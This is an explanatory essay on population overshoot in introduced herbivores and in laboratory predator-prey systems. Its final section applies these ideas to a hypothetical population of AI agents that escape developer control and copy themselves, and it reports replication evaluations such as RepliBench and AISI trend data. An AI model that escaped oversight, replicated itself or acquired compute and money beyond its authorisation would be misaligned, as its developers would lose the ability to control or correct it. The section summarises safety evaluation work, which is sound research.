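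Caughley never called the decline a crash. Gunn and colleagues suspect that biologists came to expect crashes because of two memorable graphs, Klein's graph of St. Matthew and Caughley's graph of mule deer on the Kaibab plateau in Arizona. Caughley argued in his paper that the evidence for the famous Kaibab irruption was anecdotal, but readers remembered his graph better than his argument.

The model also predicts that a herd on a large range should spread outward like a wave, with the highest density at the front and depleted pasture behind. The herd can therefore still be growing after the land around the release site is depleted. *Irruptive dynamics of introduced caribou on Adak Island, Alaska* (Ricca, Van Vuren and colleagues, 2014) reports this pattern outside the calving season, when the most crowded areas shifted outward as the herd grew. During calving, the caribou kept returning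 to the same ground although other suitable land was available. On Southampton Island in Hudson Bay there was no wave. *Dynamics of an Introduced Caribou Population* (Heard and Ouellet, 1994) reports that caribou released there in 1967 spread quickly to all the suitable habitat.

The Pararaki possums may have reached the fourth stage. Thomas and colleagues found that catches, after a second drop in 1977, had recovered by 1989 to nearly their 1965–76 level. The possums' average body weight was still falling, though, so the recovery may not last. The 1945 survey may have made the first decline larger, because it killed more than 1,400 of an estimated 1,787 possums along the trap line. Thomas and colleagues argue that trapping may have sped up the decline but didn't deepen it, since later catches were similar on previously untrapped lines.

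### Four models and seven herds

Forsyth and Caley made the first serious attempt to test the stages against counts, fitting four models to each of seven herds. The first was the theta-logistic, which Louw and colleagues used for the Telperion zebra. It can't produce an irruption at a large herbivore's growth rate. The second was the delayed logistic. Forsyth and Caley wrote the other two themselves and named them after Leopold and Caughley.

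The Leopold model adds a surplus, S, to the carrying capacity and takes it away in equal yearly steps until it is gone in year t_K:

$$N_{t+1}=N_t\exp\left\{r\left[1-\frac{N_t}{K+S\,(1-t/t_K)}\right]\right\}$$

After year t_K, only K limits the herd. S is the number of extra animals that the range can support on the day of release. The Caughley model is the same except that the herd responds to its size T years earlier, which makes the decline deeper and causes herd size to oscillate before it settles.

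A model with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, so Forsyth and Caley compared the models by a score that charges for each one, Akaike's information criterion corrected for small samples:

$$\text{AICc} = 2k-2\ln L+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of counts, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the actual counts are under the model. A lower score is better. For domestic sheep in western New South Wales, with 98 yearly counts, the Caughley model has k = 6 and ln L = 18.11, for a score of −23.3. The Leopold model has k = 5 and ln L = 14.82, for a score of −19.0. The gap of 4.3 favours the Caughley model by about nine to one. Forsyth and Caley treated any model within two units of the best as plausible.

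| Herd | Best-supported model | r | K | Lag (years) | Surplus, and years to exhaust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic sheep, New South Wales | Caughley | 0.171 | 6.27 million | 3 | 24.66 million, 39 |
| Ibex, Swiss National Park | Delayed logistic | 0.138 | 200 | 8 | – |
| Reindeer, St. George | Leopold | 0.422 | 45 | – | 500, 15 |
| Reindeer, St. Paul | Delayed logistic | 0.194 | 343 | 12 | – |
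| Reindeer, Svalbard | Leopold | 0.296 | 96 | – | 3,830, 16 |
| Bighorn sheep, Ram Mountain, Canada | Delayed logistic | 0.085 | 86 | 9 | – |
| Red deer, Isle of Rum, Scotland | Delayed logistic or theta-logistic | 0.057 | 323 | 5 | – |

Forsyth and Caley concluded that six of the seven herds had irrupted and that the red deer on Rum had not. The first five herds in the table were on new range. The bighorn sheep and red deer were long established, and their numbers rose when people stopped removing them. Caughley had predicted milder irruptions in such herds because earlier generations would already have eaten the surplus food. The results for these herds are consistent with his prediction, but there are only two of them.

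For the bighorn sheep, the Leopold model scored slightly better than the delayed logistic. But Forsyth and Caley rejected it as unreasonable because it required a surplus of 43,281 sheep that disappeared in two years, on a mountain with a carrying capacity of 116.

### What the fitted lags imply

In the delayed logistic, a herd overshoots when rT is above about 0.37 and keeps cycling when it is above about 1.57. Those thresholds apply to continuous growth. Forsyth and Caley's models use yearly steps, which add about half a year to the effective lag, but correcting for this changes little here.

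St. Paul has an rT of 0.194 × 12 = 2.3, well into the range for lasting cycles. The ibex, at 0.138 × 8 = 1.1, should overshoot and then settle after a few shrinking swings. The bighorn sheep, at 0.77, should also have shrinking swings. Rum's rT is 0.29, too low for any overshoot, yet the delayed logistic had the best score there, by only 0.19 units over the theta-logistic, so a herd can fit an "irruptive" model without irrupting.

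The delayed logistic beat the Leopold model by 8 units on St. Paul. This is much weaker evidence for delay over depletion than it appears, because the delayed logistic produces nearly the same curve as a model with the opposite assumption about the range. Starting from 25 animals with no crowding before the release, the delayed logistic peaks at about 1,530 reindeer in year 26 and falls to about 16 by year 39. Huzimura and Matsuyama's finite-stock model, in which the food never grows back, peaks at about 1,520 in year 28.

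The delayed logistic and resource depletion would differ after the crash. In the delayed logistic, the range is as good as ever, so the herd falls to about one animal around 1957 and then builds up to another peak, which a single reindeer can't do. A full cycle would also take around 50 years or more, and the counts cover only 39. Forsyth and Caley suggest that the carrying capacity (K) of the two Pribilof Islands, St. Paul and St. George, may effectively have been zero, because the reindeer apparently ate almost nothing but lichen.

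### How far to trust the test

Forsyth and Caley wanted herds with at least 20 yearly counts from the time of introduction, no hunting or mammalian predators, and a complete census every year. Only the ibex met all three conditions. Seven animals arrived in 1920, and the park counted them every year until 1989 except during 1941–43. On the Pribilofs, people killed an average of 5% of the reindeer a year and as many as 28% in one year, enough to nearly cause a crash without any other losses. The New South Wales sheep were livestock, so their numbers also depended on how many sheep graziers chose to keep.

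Nobody had measured the food available to any of the seven herds. In the Leopold and Caughley models, the surplus shrinks by the same amount every year, whether the range holds 15 animals or 2,000. But a herd depleting its food would do most of the damage when its numbers were near their peak. A good fit therefore shows only that the ceiling on herd size fell, which a worsening climate could cause just as well as grazing. Forsyth and Caley call their version of depletion simplistic but good enough for comparing hypotheses.

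The scatter around the fitted curves is also large. On St. Paul, a typical count differs from the model by a factor of nearly 1.5, although the biologist who published the counts thought they were within 10% of the truth. Forsyth and Caley treated all the scatter as counting error. Most of it was probably real variation in population size, caused by bad winters, hunting or something else that the four models leave out. AICc does not show this problem, because it only ranks the models against each other.

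Publication bias is another problem. As Forsyth and Caley point out, a herd that grows rapidly and then crashes is more likely to be written up than one that levels off. Their minimum standards for the data can only partly correct for this, so "six out of seven" is a poor estimate of how often introduced herds irrupt.

A longer record of a native species supports their general picture. White, Bruggeman and Garrott (2007), in *Irruptive population dynamics in Yellowstone pronghorn*, ran similar models on 89 years of counts of pronghorn, an antelope-like animal of the American West. Park managers removed more than 1,100 pronghorn between 1947 and 1966, reducing the herd from about 700 to 150. After the removals stopped, the herd stayed between 100 and 190 for about 15 years, then climbed to about 600 by 1991 and fell to 235 by 1995. The model predicts the peak, the fall and the lower plateau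 that followed, but not the 15-year delay before the herd grew. White and colleagues say only that damaged sagebrush was "perhaps" the reason for the fall.

### St. Paul and St. George

The two Pribilof reindeer herds come closest to a repeated experiment. Both began in 1911, with 25 animals on St. Paul and 15 on St. George. The islands lie in the same part of the Bering Sea and differ in area by only about 14%. St. Paul's herd peaked at 2,046 in 1938 and was down to 8 in 1950. St. George's herd peaked at 222 after only 11 years and then fell. According to Klein and Shulski, it stayed at about 40 to 60 for the next 15 years. St. Paul's peak density was eight times St. George's.

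The Leopold model describes the St. George herd fairly well. With the fitted values, the modelled herd peaks at about 240 animals in year 10 and then declines towards 45. However, it has to grow by 52% a year at first, while the species' maximum is thought to be around 35%.

It is also hard to interpret a K of 45 as the number of reindeer the island could feed. In 1980 people brought in more reindeer from St. Paul, and by 2009 the St. George herd had passed 300, more than its original peak. The lichen may have recovered during the decades when there were few reindeer to eat it, or food may not have been limiting the herd. Klein and Shulski note that St. George's reindeer live close to the village and its road, which makes them easier to hunt than those on St. Paul. They think this probably contributed to the difference between the herds.

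Terrain may matter too. When Klein walked the southern part of St. George in 2001, he found the lichen heavily grazed and shattered. North of the road, on rough young lava, lichen was plentiful and hardly grazed. He saw this 79 years after the first peak, so it is weak evidence of conditions in 1922. But if reindeer also avoided the lava then, their usable range was much smaller than the island.

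The same species, released in the same year on neighbouring islands, greatly overshot on one but had only a small irruption on the other, St. George. Hunting may have shaped the smaller irruption as much as lichen supply did, but the St. George records are too sparse to determine how much each contributed.

### Hagemeister, South Georgia and the Aleutians

Reindeer on Hagemeister Island, off southwestern Alaska, depleted their lichen, but the herd didn't collapse. Walsh and Goward (2021), in *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska*, report that people released 71 reindeer there in 1965 and the herd grew to more than 1,000. By 1973 the overgrazing was obvious, and someone recommended cutting the herd to 450, but nobody did. By 1992 the main lichen sites had almost no lichen left. About 300 reindeer died that year, and the US Fish and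 Wildlife Service then removed the rest.

With 952 reindeer on the island in 1991, a loss of 300 just qualifies as a crash, but it doesn't look much like starvation on a range stripped of food. According to *Ecology Of Reindeer On Hagemeister Island, Alaska* (1994), over 90% of the dead were adult bulls, which go into winter thin after the autumn rut, and bad snow conditions seem to have killed them. The study found no conclusive evidence that food was limiting the herd. In 1993 about 70% of the females were pregnant, and even some calves had conceived. Before the die-off, the herd had fluctuated around 800 for years even though the lichen was poor, presumably because the reindeer ate other plants.

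Walsh and Goward think that removing the reindeer spared the island the worse damage seen on St. Matthew. That is plausible, but the removal also made it impossible to test. Their lichen measurements are more useful. Average lichen weight rose from 504 kilograms per hectare in 2003 to 795 in 2015, compared with 5,000 to 6,700 on similar ungrazed land. With these figures, the logistic equation for self-renewing food gives a regrowth rate of about 0.043 a year, close to St. Matthew's 0.038 and again far too slow to keep up with a young reindeer herd.

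Writers often cite the reindeer of South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, as another irruption. Forsyth and Caley say the case seems to fit but has too few counts to test. Gunn and colleagues criticize a well-known book about the South Georgia herd for making the declines on two Alaskan islands, St. Paul and St. Matthew, look more alike than they were. The book shows the two graphs side by side, but the years on the St. Paul graph are squeezed to half the width. Redrawn to the same scale, the declines look very different.

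The Aleutian Islands, farther south, have milder winters and more grass. Swanson and Barker (1992) write in *Assessment of Alaska reindeer populations and range conditions* that reindeer thrive there without lichen in winter. Around 1990 there were about 4,500 on Umnak and some 2,000 on Atka, or roughly five per square kilometre, about a quarter of the peak densities on St. Paul and St. Matthew. But the same paper reports that the first 16 reindeer to reach Alaska, landed in 1891 on the neighbouring Aleutian islands of Unalaska and Amaknak, starved for lack of lichen.

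The record doesn't support counting the Aleutian herds among those that never died off. Ecologists who have studied Atka, where reindeer have lived for about a century, place its herd in the fourth stage, after an overshoot and a decline. These accounts describe no crash comparable to St. Matthew's, but patchy counts could easily miss a smaller one.

Adak has the best counts in the chain, and hunting explains most of the change in herd size there. The herd grew from 23 caribou, released in 1958 and 1959, to about 200 in a decade. Sailors and airmen from the naval base then shot about a third of the herd in a typical year, and it stayed between 200 and 600. After the base closed in the 1990s, the reported kill dropped to around 3% and the herd grew to 2,750 by 2005. Surveys that ended in 1990 would have suggested that caribou don't irrupt on Adak. By 2012 growth had slowed, with the herd at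 about 2,900. Reported hunting had picked up again, but Ricca and colleagues found that it couldn't explain the slowdown alone. In their simulations, a lot of unreported hunting combined with the first effects of crowding could produce it.

### Koalas that starved in a spring

Testing for overshoot requires measurements of the animals and their food in the same years. The reindeer records mostly lack these, but they exist for an introduced population of koalas at Cape Otway in Victoria, Australia. Wildlife managers moved about 75 koalas there from French Island during the 1980s and released them in about 450 hectares of woodland dominated by manna gum, one of the koala's favourite food trees.

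Whisson, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to Respond to Food Resource Decline Has Catastrophic Consequences for Koalas*, counted koalas at six sites each September and graded the trees:

| September | Koalas per hectare | Trees highly or completely defoliated |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 2012 | 14.2 | 43% |
| 2013 | 18.4 | 71% |

The researchers also tracked koalas with radio collars. Of the 21 still alive in September 2013, 15 (71.4%) were dead by the end of November. The share of badly defoliated trees was also 71.4%, by coincidence. Some of the 15 starved, and the researchers or officials put down others that were close to starving. Eight females abandoned their young. The six survivors had moved up to 500 metres to small patches where the trees still had leaves.

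The Cape Otway crash is among the clearest field cases of overshoot. The population was growing by 35% a year, the food was visibly disappearing, and the koalas starved in spring in a mild climate. The case is also relevant to the dispute over St. Matthew, where Miller and colleagues doubted that crowding could cause such a sudden crash. At the beginning of September, only one of the 21 koalas at Cape Otway was in poor condition and nine of the 12 females had young, but about ten weeks later most of the collared animals were dead.

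One site with 21 collared koalas is a small sample, and koalas are less mobile than reindeer, which can walk to the other end of an island when food runs out. Koalas eat the leaves of a few kinds of tree, and these ones lived in home ranges of about a hectare or less. When the leaves ran out, most of them shifted by less than 150 metres, although a large forest with other edible eucalypts stood within three kilometres. Whisson and colleagues attribute this to the koalas' attachment to places that had served them well for years.

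Koalas have stripped their trees and starved in southern Australia since at least 1908. This has happened most often on islands and where people had introduced koalas, but also in native populations.

### Sheep that crash and come back

People introduced Soay sheep to Hirta, in the St. Kilda islands off western Scotland, where the sheep run wild and have no predators. Every three to nine years the population crashes, with up to 60% of the sheep dying in one season, and then it recovers.

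For *Unpacking multi-trophic herbivore-grass-endophyte interactions*, Vicari, Puentes and colleagues (2018) worked on Hirta through one of these crashes. The island had 1,449 sheep in the summer of 1991, or about 227 per square kilometre. Many died in February and March 1992, and that summer's count was 957, a fall of about a third. By the summer of 1993 it was 1,283. Crashes usually followed summers in which the population had reached about 1,200, so it was again large enough to crash.

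The researchers measured the effect on the food by comparing grass inside fenced plots with grazed grass outside. Grazing reduced the growth of the turf, especially when there were most sheep. The plants may also have become more poisonous. Red fescue, the sheep's preferred food, contains a fungus that produces a compound toxic to livestock, and the amount of fungus in the leaves peaked close to the crash. In a greenhouse, cutting the grass raised the concentration of the poison. Earlier work had found that signs of starvation in the sheep are strongest just before a crash and ease in the survivors.

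The field study lasted three summers, so it can't fully separate the effect of crowding from that of the weather in those years. Weather and parasites also affect the sheep, and Vicari and colleagues claim only that feedback from grazing is "likely to influence" sheep numbers. More important for overshoot, repeated crashes have not visibly degraded the island's pasture. Grass grows from the base and recovers within a season or two, so each generation of sheep starts with roughly the same range. Hirta therefore behaves like the delayed models with a fixed K, unlike St. Matthew, which behaves like the finite-stock model.

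### Counting introductions

The nearest thing to an overall rate comes from the biologist Nigel Leader-Williams, who in 1988 listed 31 introductions of reindeer and caribou to islands or isolated parts of islands around the world. By Heard and Ouellet's summary, five failed at the start and the other 26 (84%) "entered irruptive oscillations". That percentage isn't the rate of overshoot, because a herd can enter an irruption just by growing fast. Five of the 26 were too recent to judge, and another, the Southampton herd, was still growing by almost 28% a year in 1991 with no sign of slowing.

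Of the 18 introductions with a clear outcome, Leader-Williams counted 11 successes and seven failures. Island size, latitude and whether caribou had lived there before made no apparent difference, but winter food did. Every success was on a range where the animals wintered mainly on grasses, sedges and other rooted plants rather than lichen. A successful herd may still have overshot, as the Soay sheep regularly do, so these results are better evidence of which herds last than of which ones overshoot.

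Gunn and colleagues count at least nine crashes of introduced reindeer on the seven Alaskan islands with enough data to plot, so crashes are common in these herds. At least five came in severe winters, when it is hard to tell hunger caused by grazing from hunger caused by snow. The circumstances of the other four are unclear.

The 48 caribou that founded the Southampton Island herd came from neighbouring Coats Island, where caribou were more crowded. In some years many of the Coats caribou died over the winter, while the Southampton herd had no such losses. Heard and Ouellet infer that bad weather kills more caribou where there are more of them. A comparison of two islands can't establish that, since their snow and plants may differ. The Southampton caribou also depended heavily on lichen in winter, and at its rate of growth the herd would soon have been as crowded as the one on Coats. Heard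 and Ouellet thought a dramatic crash was the most likely outcome unless managers stepped in.

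## What keeps a consumer from exhausting its base

The island herds whose numbers settled differed from the St. Matthew herd in their plants, weather and how heavily people hunted them, so field records can't easily show which difference mattered. In a laboratory, a researcher can change one condition at a time. Most of the experiments use a predator and its prey rather than a grazer and its plants, but in both cases the consumer multiplies by eating something that also has to multiply.

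### Gause's tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause described experiments with two single-celled organisms. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, and *Didinium* eats *Paramecium*, needing one about every three hours. The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had predicted that predator and prey populations would rise and fall in endless cycles, because the predators would become scarce before they caught the last prey.

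Gause put five *Paramecium* into half a cubic centimetre of clear oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The *Didinium* multiplied, ate every *Paramecium* and starved. The same thing happened when he added the predators earlier or later, and when he used a large vessel holding hundreds of thousands of organisms. It also happened when he kept the bacteria that *Paramecium* eat at a steady level, so the prey died out with plenty of food left.

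Gause thought the prediction failed because *Didinium* keep dividing when food runs short. He moved three normal individuals to a medium without prey, and a day later there were 7.1 on average. They were smaller but could still hunt. Hunger therefore increased the number of hunters at first, which is an extreme case of the delay that body reserves cause.

### A refuge for the food

In the next experiments, Gause used broth with a thick sediment. *Paramecium* gather in the sediment, where *Didinium* can't catch them. Tubes that started alike now had different outcomes. After two days, the predators had eaten all the prey in four of 30 tubes. The other 26 still held both species, with between two and 38 *Paramecium* in each. In a second set of 25 tubes, eight contained only *Paramecium* after six days because the *Didinium* had starved.

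A refuge for the food keeps the consumer alive only if enough food leaves the refuge. In those eight tubes, the food survived in its refuge but the consumer died out. Much the same happened on Coronation Island, where deer survived in rough terrain while the wolves dwindled to one.

The hypothetical pasture from the depletion models shows how much is enough. It holds 500 tons when full and regrows at a rate of up to 20% a year. Suppose 50 tons stand where the animals can't graze, and all the new growth spreads onto ground where they can. Even after the herd has eaten everything else, the pasture produces

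$$0.2 \times 50 \times \left(1-\frac{50}{500}\right) = 9 \text{ tons a year}$$

This feeds nine animals that eat a ton each. A refuge of 138 tons would feed 20, so a herd of 40 would still lose half its animals. A refuge of this kind therefore limits the herd's decline but doesn't prevent it.

### New arrivals and empty patches

Gause also tried repeated immigration, adding one *Paramecium* and one *Didinium* every third day to a dish without a refuge. The first *Didinium* found almost nothing to eat and died, and the prey multiplied. The next one arrived when prey were plentiful, and its descendants ate them all and starved. The next *Paramecium* started the cycle again. The populations returned only because Gause kept adding new individuals, and every cycle included a complete collapse.

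In work published in 1958, the entomologist Carl Huffaker looked for a layout in which predator and prey could last without newcomers. The prey was the six-spotted mite, which feeds on oranges, and the predator was another mite. He set oranges out on trays in the dark at 28°C, sealed off part of each one to control the amount of food, and filled some of the gaps with rubber balls. He replaced a quarter of the oranges every 11 days, according to a reading group's summary, *Experimental Studies on Predation* (2015).

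Several of his layouts offered the same total food in different arrangements:

| Layout | Exposed surface, in whole oranges | Waves of predator and prey |
|---|---|---|
| 4 half-exposed oranges, close together | 2 | 1 |
| 4 half-exposed oranges among 36 balls | 2 | 1 |
| 20 oranges, a tenth exposed, among 20 balls | 2 | 1 |
| 6 fully exposed oranges, close together | 6 | 1 |
| 120 oranges, a twentieth exposed | 6 | 1 |
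| 120 oranges, a twentieth exposed, with posts and a fan | 6 | 3 |

In every layout with a single wave, the predators died out, and the prey died out or nearly did. In the last layout, barriers of petroleum jelly slowed the predators, while the prey could climb small wooden posts and drift away on silk threads in the breeze from the fan. The predators couldn't drift, so the prey reached empty oranges and multiplied there before the predators arrived. According to Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, a textbook chapter, the experiment lasted eight months. The predators eventually overexploited the prey in this layout too.

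The three layouts with six oranges' worth of food show that the arrangement mattered, since the total food was the same. They don't show which feature mattered most, because in the last step Huffaker added the posts and the fan and started with one prey mite on every orange. According to the reading group, he began with duplicates but replaced failed designs with improved ones, so the three waves come from very few runs. In 1963 Huffaker and two co-workers reported a better result with food spread over three wire shelves in a cabinet. Predator and prey lasted 490 days, until a disease ended the experiment.

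Movement prevented extinction in these experiments because the patches emptied at different times and the prey spread faster than the predators. Grazing animals, however, usually move faster than their food plants spread. A herd can delay a shortage by walking to fresh pasture, but if the old pasture takes decades to recover, the herd eventually runs out of fresh pasture.

### Fast renewal and rich supplies

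Food that regrows faster than the consumers can eat it down gives them time to adjust, as the renewal equations show. A larger supply does not have the same effect, and in several experiments it made collapse more likely. When Huffaker and his co-workers tripled the prey mites' food and changed nothing else, the predators overexploited their prey every time, after a single boom. The extra food seems to have produced so many predators that they could search every patch.

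*Didinium* gave a similar result. Luckinbill (1974), in *The effects of space and enrichment on a predator-prey system*, kept this predator and another species of *Paramecium* together for a long time in a large volume with little bacterial food. The predators caught all the prey in small volumes, and also in large volumes when bacteria were abundant. Luckinbill (1973), in *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, thickened the medium with methyl cellulose, so predators met prey less often and the two lasted longer together. But a delay in the predators' response still made the population swings grow.

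The ecologist Michael Rosenzweig described this effect in models in 1971 and called it the paradox of enrichment. A common version gives the food this equation:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = cX\left(1-\frac{X}{X_{\max}}\right)-\frac{aXN}{H+X}$$

N is the number of consumers, a is the most that one of them can eat, and H is the amount of food at which it eats half that much. If X* is the amount at which the consumers' births and deaths balance, the two populations settle only when

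$$X_{\max} < 2X^{*}+H$$

Suppose a predator population holds steady when there are 50 prey, and each predator eats at half its maximum rate when there are 100. If the habitat can support fewer than 200 prey, both populations settle at steady levels. If it can support more, they cycle, and a richer habitat brings both closer to zero in each cycle. The predator population still needs only 50 prey to maintain its numbers, so a richer habitat gives it more prey to eat before hunger slows its growth.

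### Other foods

A second food can sustain a consumer when the first runs short, as sea grass did for the reindeer on St. Paul. But it also lets the consumer go on depleting the food it prefers. On St. Matthew, other plants kept the herd growing after the lichen on its old winter range was nearly gone.

The brown tree snake is an extreme case. It reached the Pacific island of Guam by accident shortly after the Second World War and spread across the island in about two decades. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) reports that it wiped out or seriously reduced most of the 25 resident bird species. Ten of the 12 forest bird species disappeared from the island. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* recounts that the island's wildlife agency hired the pathologist Julie Savidge to look for a disease, the first suspected cause, but she found none and concluded that the snake was responsible.

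Guam's brown tree snakes did not die out with the birds. According to the National Academies, they also eat lizards, eggs, insects, mammals and discarded chicken bones, though perhaps only starving snakes scavenge. Lizards are their most common prey on Guam, and young snakes depend on them most, so each new generation still had food after the birds were gone. The snakes deplete the lizards too. When biologists removed snakes from experimental plots, one species of skink and two species of gecko increased, although another species of skink did not.

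It is much less certain how far the snake population fell after the birds disappeared. The snake is nocturnal and secretive, and few people noticed the early stages of its spread. Density estimates come from small plots, so estimating the peak density for the whole island requires a lot of extrapolation. There is strong evidence that the snake outlasted most of its bird prey, but this doesn't rule out a large decline in snakes.

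A predator that has other food can wipe out its preferred prey. Suppose a bird population can grow by 20% a year when it is scarce, and each snake kills 0.2% of the birds a year. More than 100 snakes will then reduce the bird population. If the snakes ate only birds, their numbers would eventually fall below 100, and the birds might recover. But if lizards alone support 150 snakes, the birds decline at a rate of 10% a year however rare they become, and 90% of them are gone in 23 years. If lizards support only 80 snakes, a few birds can persist.

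Snakes still kill many of Guam's remaining birds. Virginia Tech (2024) describes a study that tracked 461 fledglings between 2019 and 2022. Snakes killed 58% of the 294 that died, or about 37% of all those tracked. About half of the birds they killed were covered in saliva but not swallowed, so the snakes kill birds that are too large for them to eat, and these deaths don't depend on how much food the birds provide.

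Alternative food for a predator is less dangerous to its preferred prey when that prey has a refuge. Huffaker and Kennett (1956), in *Experimental Studies on Predation*, studied a predatory mite that hunts the cyclamen mite, a pest of strawberry plants, in California. When prey are scarce, the predator can survive on honeydew, a sugary liquid that aphids produce. It doesn't finish off the cyclamen mites because the plant gives the few that remain good hiding places. They found fairly regular population swings, with the pest always too scarce to do much economic damage.

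### Predators above the consumer

Predators can keep a herbivore from reaching the density at which it runs down its food. One of the longest records comes from Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior with moose and wolves. *The anatomy of predator–prey dynamics in a changing climate* (Wilmers, Post and Hastings, 2007) summarises an analysis of 40 years of data from the island. While wolves controlled the moose, moose numbers varied only a little and climate had small effects. Without that control, the moose increased greatly and then crashed. These are observations from one island, not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

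Predators keep a herd from exhausting its food only if they kill animals that would otherwise have lived. If 200 animals would have starved over the winter and wolves kill 150 of those first, the herd is no larger or smaller in spring than it would have been without wolves. Wolves chase their prey over long distances and mostly catch the young, the old and the weak. Lions and other ambush predators also kill many healthy adults. In simulations, Wilmers and colleagues found that ambush predators reduced swings in herd size slightly more than predators that chase their prey.

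Wilmers and colleagues also varied how often the weather was good. In one 200-year run, the chance of a good year started at 20% and rose by 20 percentage points every 50 years, to 80%. Without predators, the crashes got worse as good years became more common, because the herd could build up until a single bad year killed adults as well as young. Predators removed nearly all the swings when good years were rare, but only some when good years were common. They discarded runs in which either species died out, so their results can't show how often a predator would eliminate its prey or starve.

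### Breeding that slows in time

Crowding in large herbivores usually reduces the survival of the young first, then the birth rate, and the survival of adults last. If the early effects are strong enough, the herd stops growing while most adults are still healthy. The hartebeest and blesbok at Telperion may be examples, as their number of young per adult fell as the reserve filled. The ratio rose again in 2023, which Louw and colleagues attribute to a wetter year. This suggests that food was limiting the young, though gaps in the records prevented a statistical test.

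How quickly breeding slows when food runs low depends on how much fat a species stores. Capital breeders breed on large fat reserves, while income breeders rely mostly on current food. Income breeders have fewer young soon after food gets short, which leaves less time for the population to overshoot.

Goats are income breeders, meaning they fuel reproduction mainly with the food they are currently eating rather than with stored reserves. For *Herbivore population regulation and resource heterogeneity in a stochastic environment* (2015), Hempson, Illius and colleagues tagged 502 female goats in the Richtersveld, a desert national park in South Africa, and weighed them every two or three months for nearly three years. Where goats were more crowded, they lost more weight in the dry season, fewer became pregnant, fewer had twins, and fewer of their kids survived to weaning.

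### The worst season

The Richtersveld averages only 114 mm of rain a year, and the amount varies widely. Hempson and colleagues found that the goats there depended on a *key resource*, the part of the food supply that most affects births and deaths. This was the narrow strip of trees and bushes along the Orange River, which stays green when the plains are dry. Between 2000 and 2007, the goat population's growth depended on the length of the dry season and on the population's size the year before. Some ecologists had argued instead that in such a variable climate, weather controls herbivores and their own density hardly matters.

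Consider a range that grows 900 tons of food in the wet half of the year and 100 tons in the dry half. Each animal eats half a ton in each half. The yearly total would feed 1,000 animals, but most wet-season plants wither before the animals need them. If none of the food keeps, the range can support

$$K = \min\left(\frac{900}{0.5},\ \frac{100}{0.5}\right) = 200 \text{ animals}$$

Doubling the wet-season growth would not change this limit, but doubling the dry-season growth would raise it to 400. If each animal stored enough body fat to cover a fifth of its dry-season needs, the range could support 250. A herd of that size would eat only a small share of the wet-season plants, so it would be unlikely to deplete the plains, but it could still deplete the food by the river.

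The goat study is good evidence that crowding can matter even in a harsh, variable climate, but the goats were livestock. Herders moved them to the best pasture they could find and sold nearly all the young males. About 75% of the possible deaths were goats that disappeared without explanation, and Hempson and colleagues counted these as natural deaths. The analysis of population growth also covers only eight years.

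A yearly dry season limits a herd before it grows far past the number that the worst season can feed. If the worst season comes only once in 20 years, the herd can grow for many years on food that it won't be able to reach when that season arrives. This is why crashes got worse in Wilmers and colleagues' model as good years became more common. The winter of 1963–64 may have been one of these rare bad seasons on St. Matthew.

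| Condition | Makes a crash more likely | Makes settling more likely | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge | The consumer can reach all its food | Enough food grows out of the refuge to feed the survivors | Good for saving the food, weaker for saving the consumer |
| Renewal | Food regrows more slowly than the consumer multiplies | Food regrows faster than the consumer can eat it down | Strong in models; fits the lichen ranges |
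| Richness of the habitat | Abundant prey support a large boom in predators | A limited food supply keeps the prey from booming | Good in the laboratory, little tested in herds |
| Other foods | They run out in the same season | They last through the shortage, though the preferred food may vanish | Strong on Guam, moderate for reindeer |
| Movement | All patches empty at once | Food returns to empty patches before the consumer does | Good for mites in a few runs, doubtful for grazers |
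| Predators | None, or they take only dying animals | They kill animals that would have lived | One long island record and models |
| Breeding | It continues on body reserves | It drops soon after food gets short | Clear in *Didinium*, moderate in goats |
| Worst season | It comes rarely | It comes every year | Moderate for yearly shortages; mostly models for rare ones |

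## What a population of AI agents would consume

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Some AI researchers worry that agents could escape their developers' control and run copies of themselves on computers around the world. Such a population would last only as long as it could keep obtaining the resources its copies need. Whether it could overshoot depends first on what those resources are.

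As far as anyone knows, no such population exists yet. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect one could appear soon and give two conditions for it. An agent can fund itself when the revenue it expects, E[R], at least covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}}+C_{\text{tool}}+C_{\text{cloud}}+C_{\text{tx}}+C_{\text{retry}}$$

These costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. A group of copies can persist when new ones start up faster than other people shut them down:

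$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Both conditions describe a single moment, so meeting them doesn't show that a population will last. For a herd, the conditions would be that the animals get enough to eat and that births exceed deaths. The St. Matthew reindeer met both for about 19 years while they used up their lichen.

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an early analysis of how large such a population could become. METR suggested that agents without a legitimate business might obtain around 1% of *compute*, the computing capacity that AI models run on. The authors disagreed about growth beyond the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Unlike that fixed number, the 1% share will amount to more chips as companies build more data centres.

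### What the replication tests show

Copying an AI model means copying its *weights*, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) identifies four abilities an agent would need to spread by itself: getting hold of its weights, obtaining money or compute, installing itself on new machines, and staying there without people regaining control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these abilities separately, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

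The best model in the original tests was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, it had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is lenient, since a 7% success rate per try is enough to meet it. According to AISI's summary of *RepliBench*, models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, but failed completely at a simple version of the identity checks that banks use.

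AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly scores rose. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining compute and money, the resources they would consume, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access, which correspond to reproduction and survival. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate unprompted, and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time.

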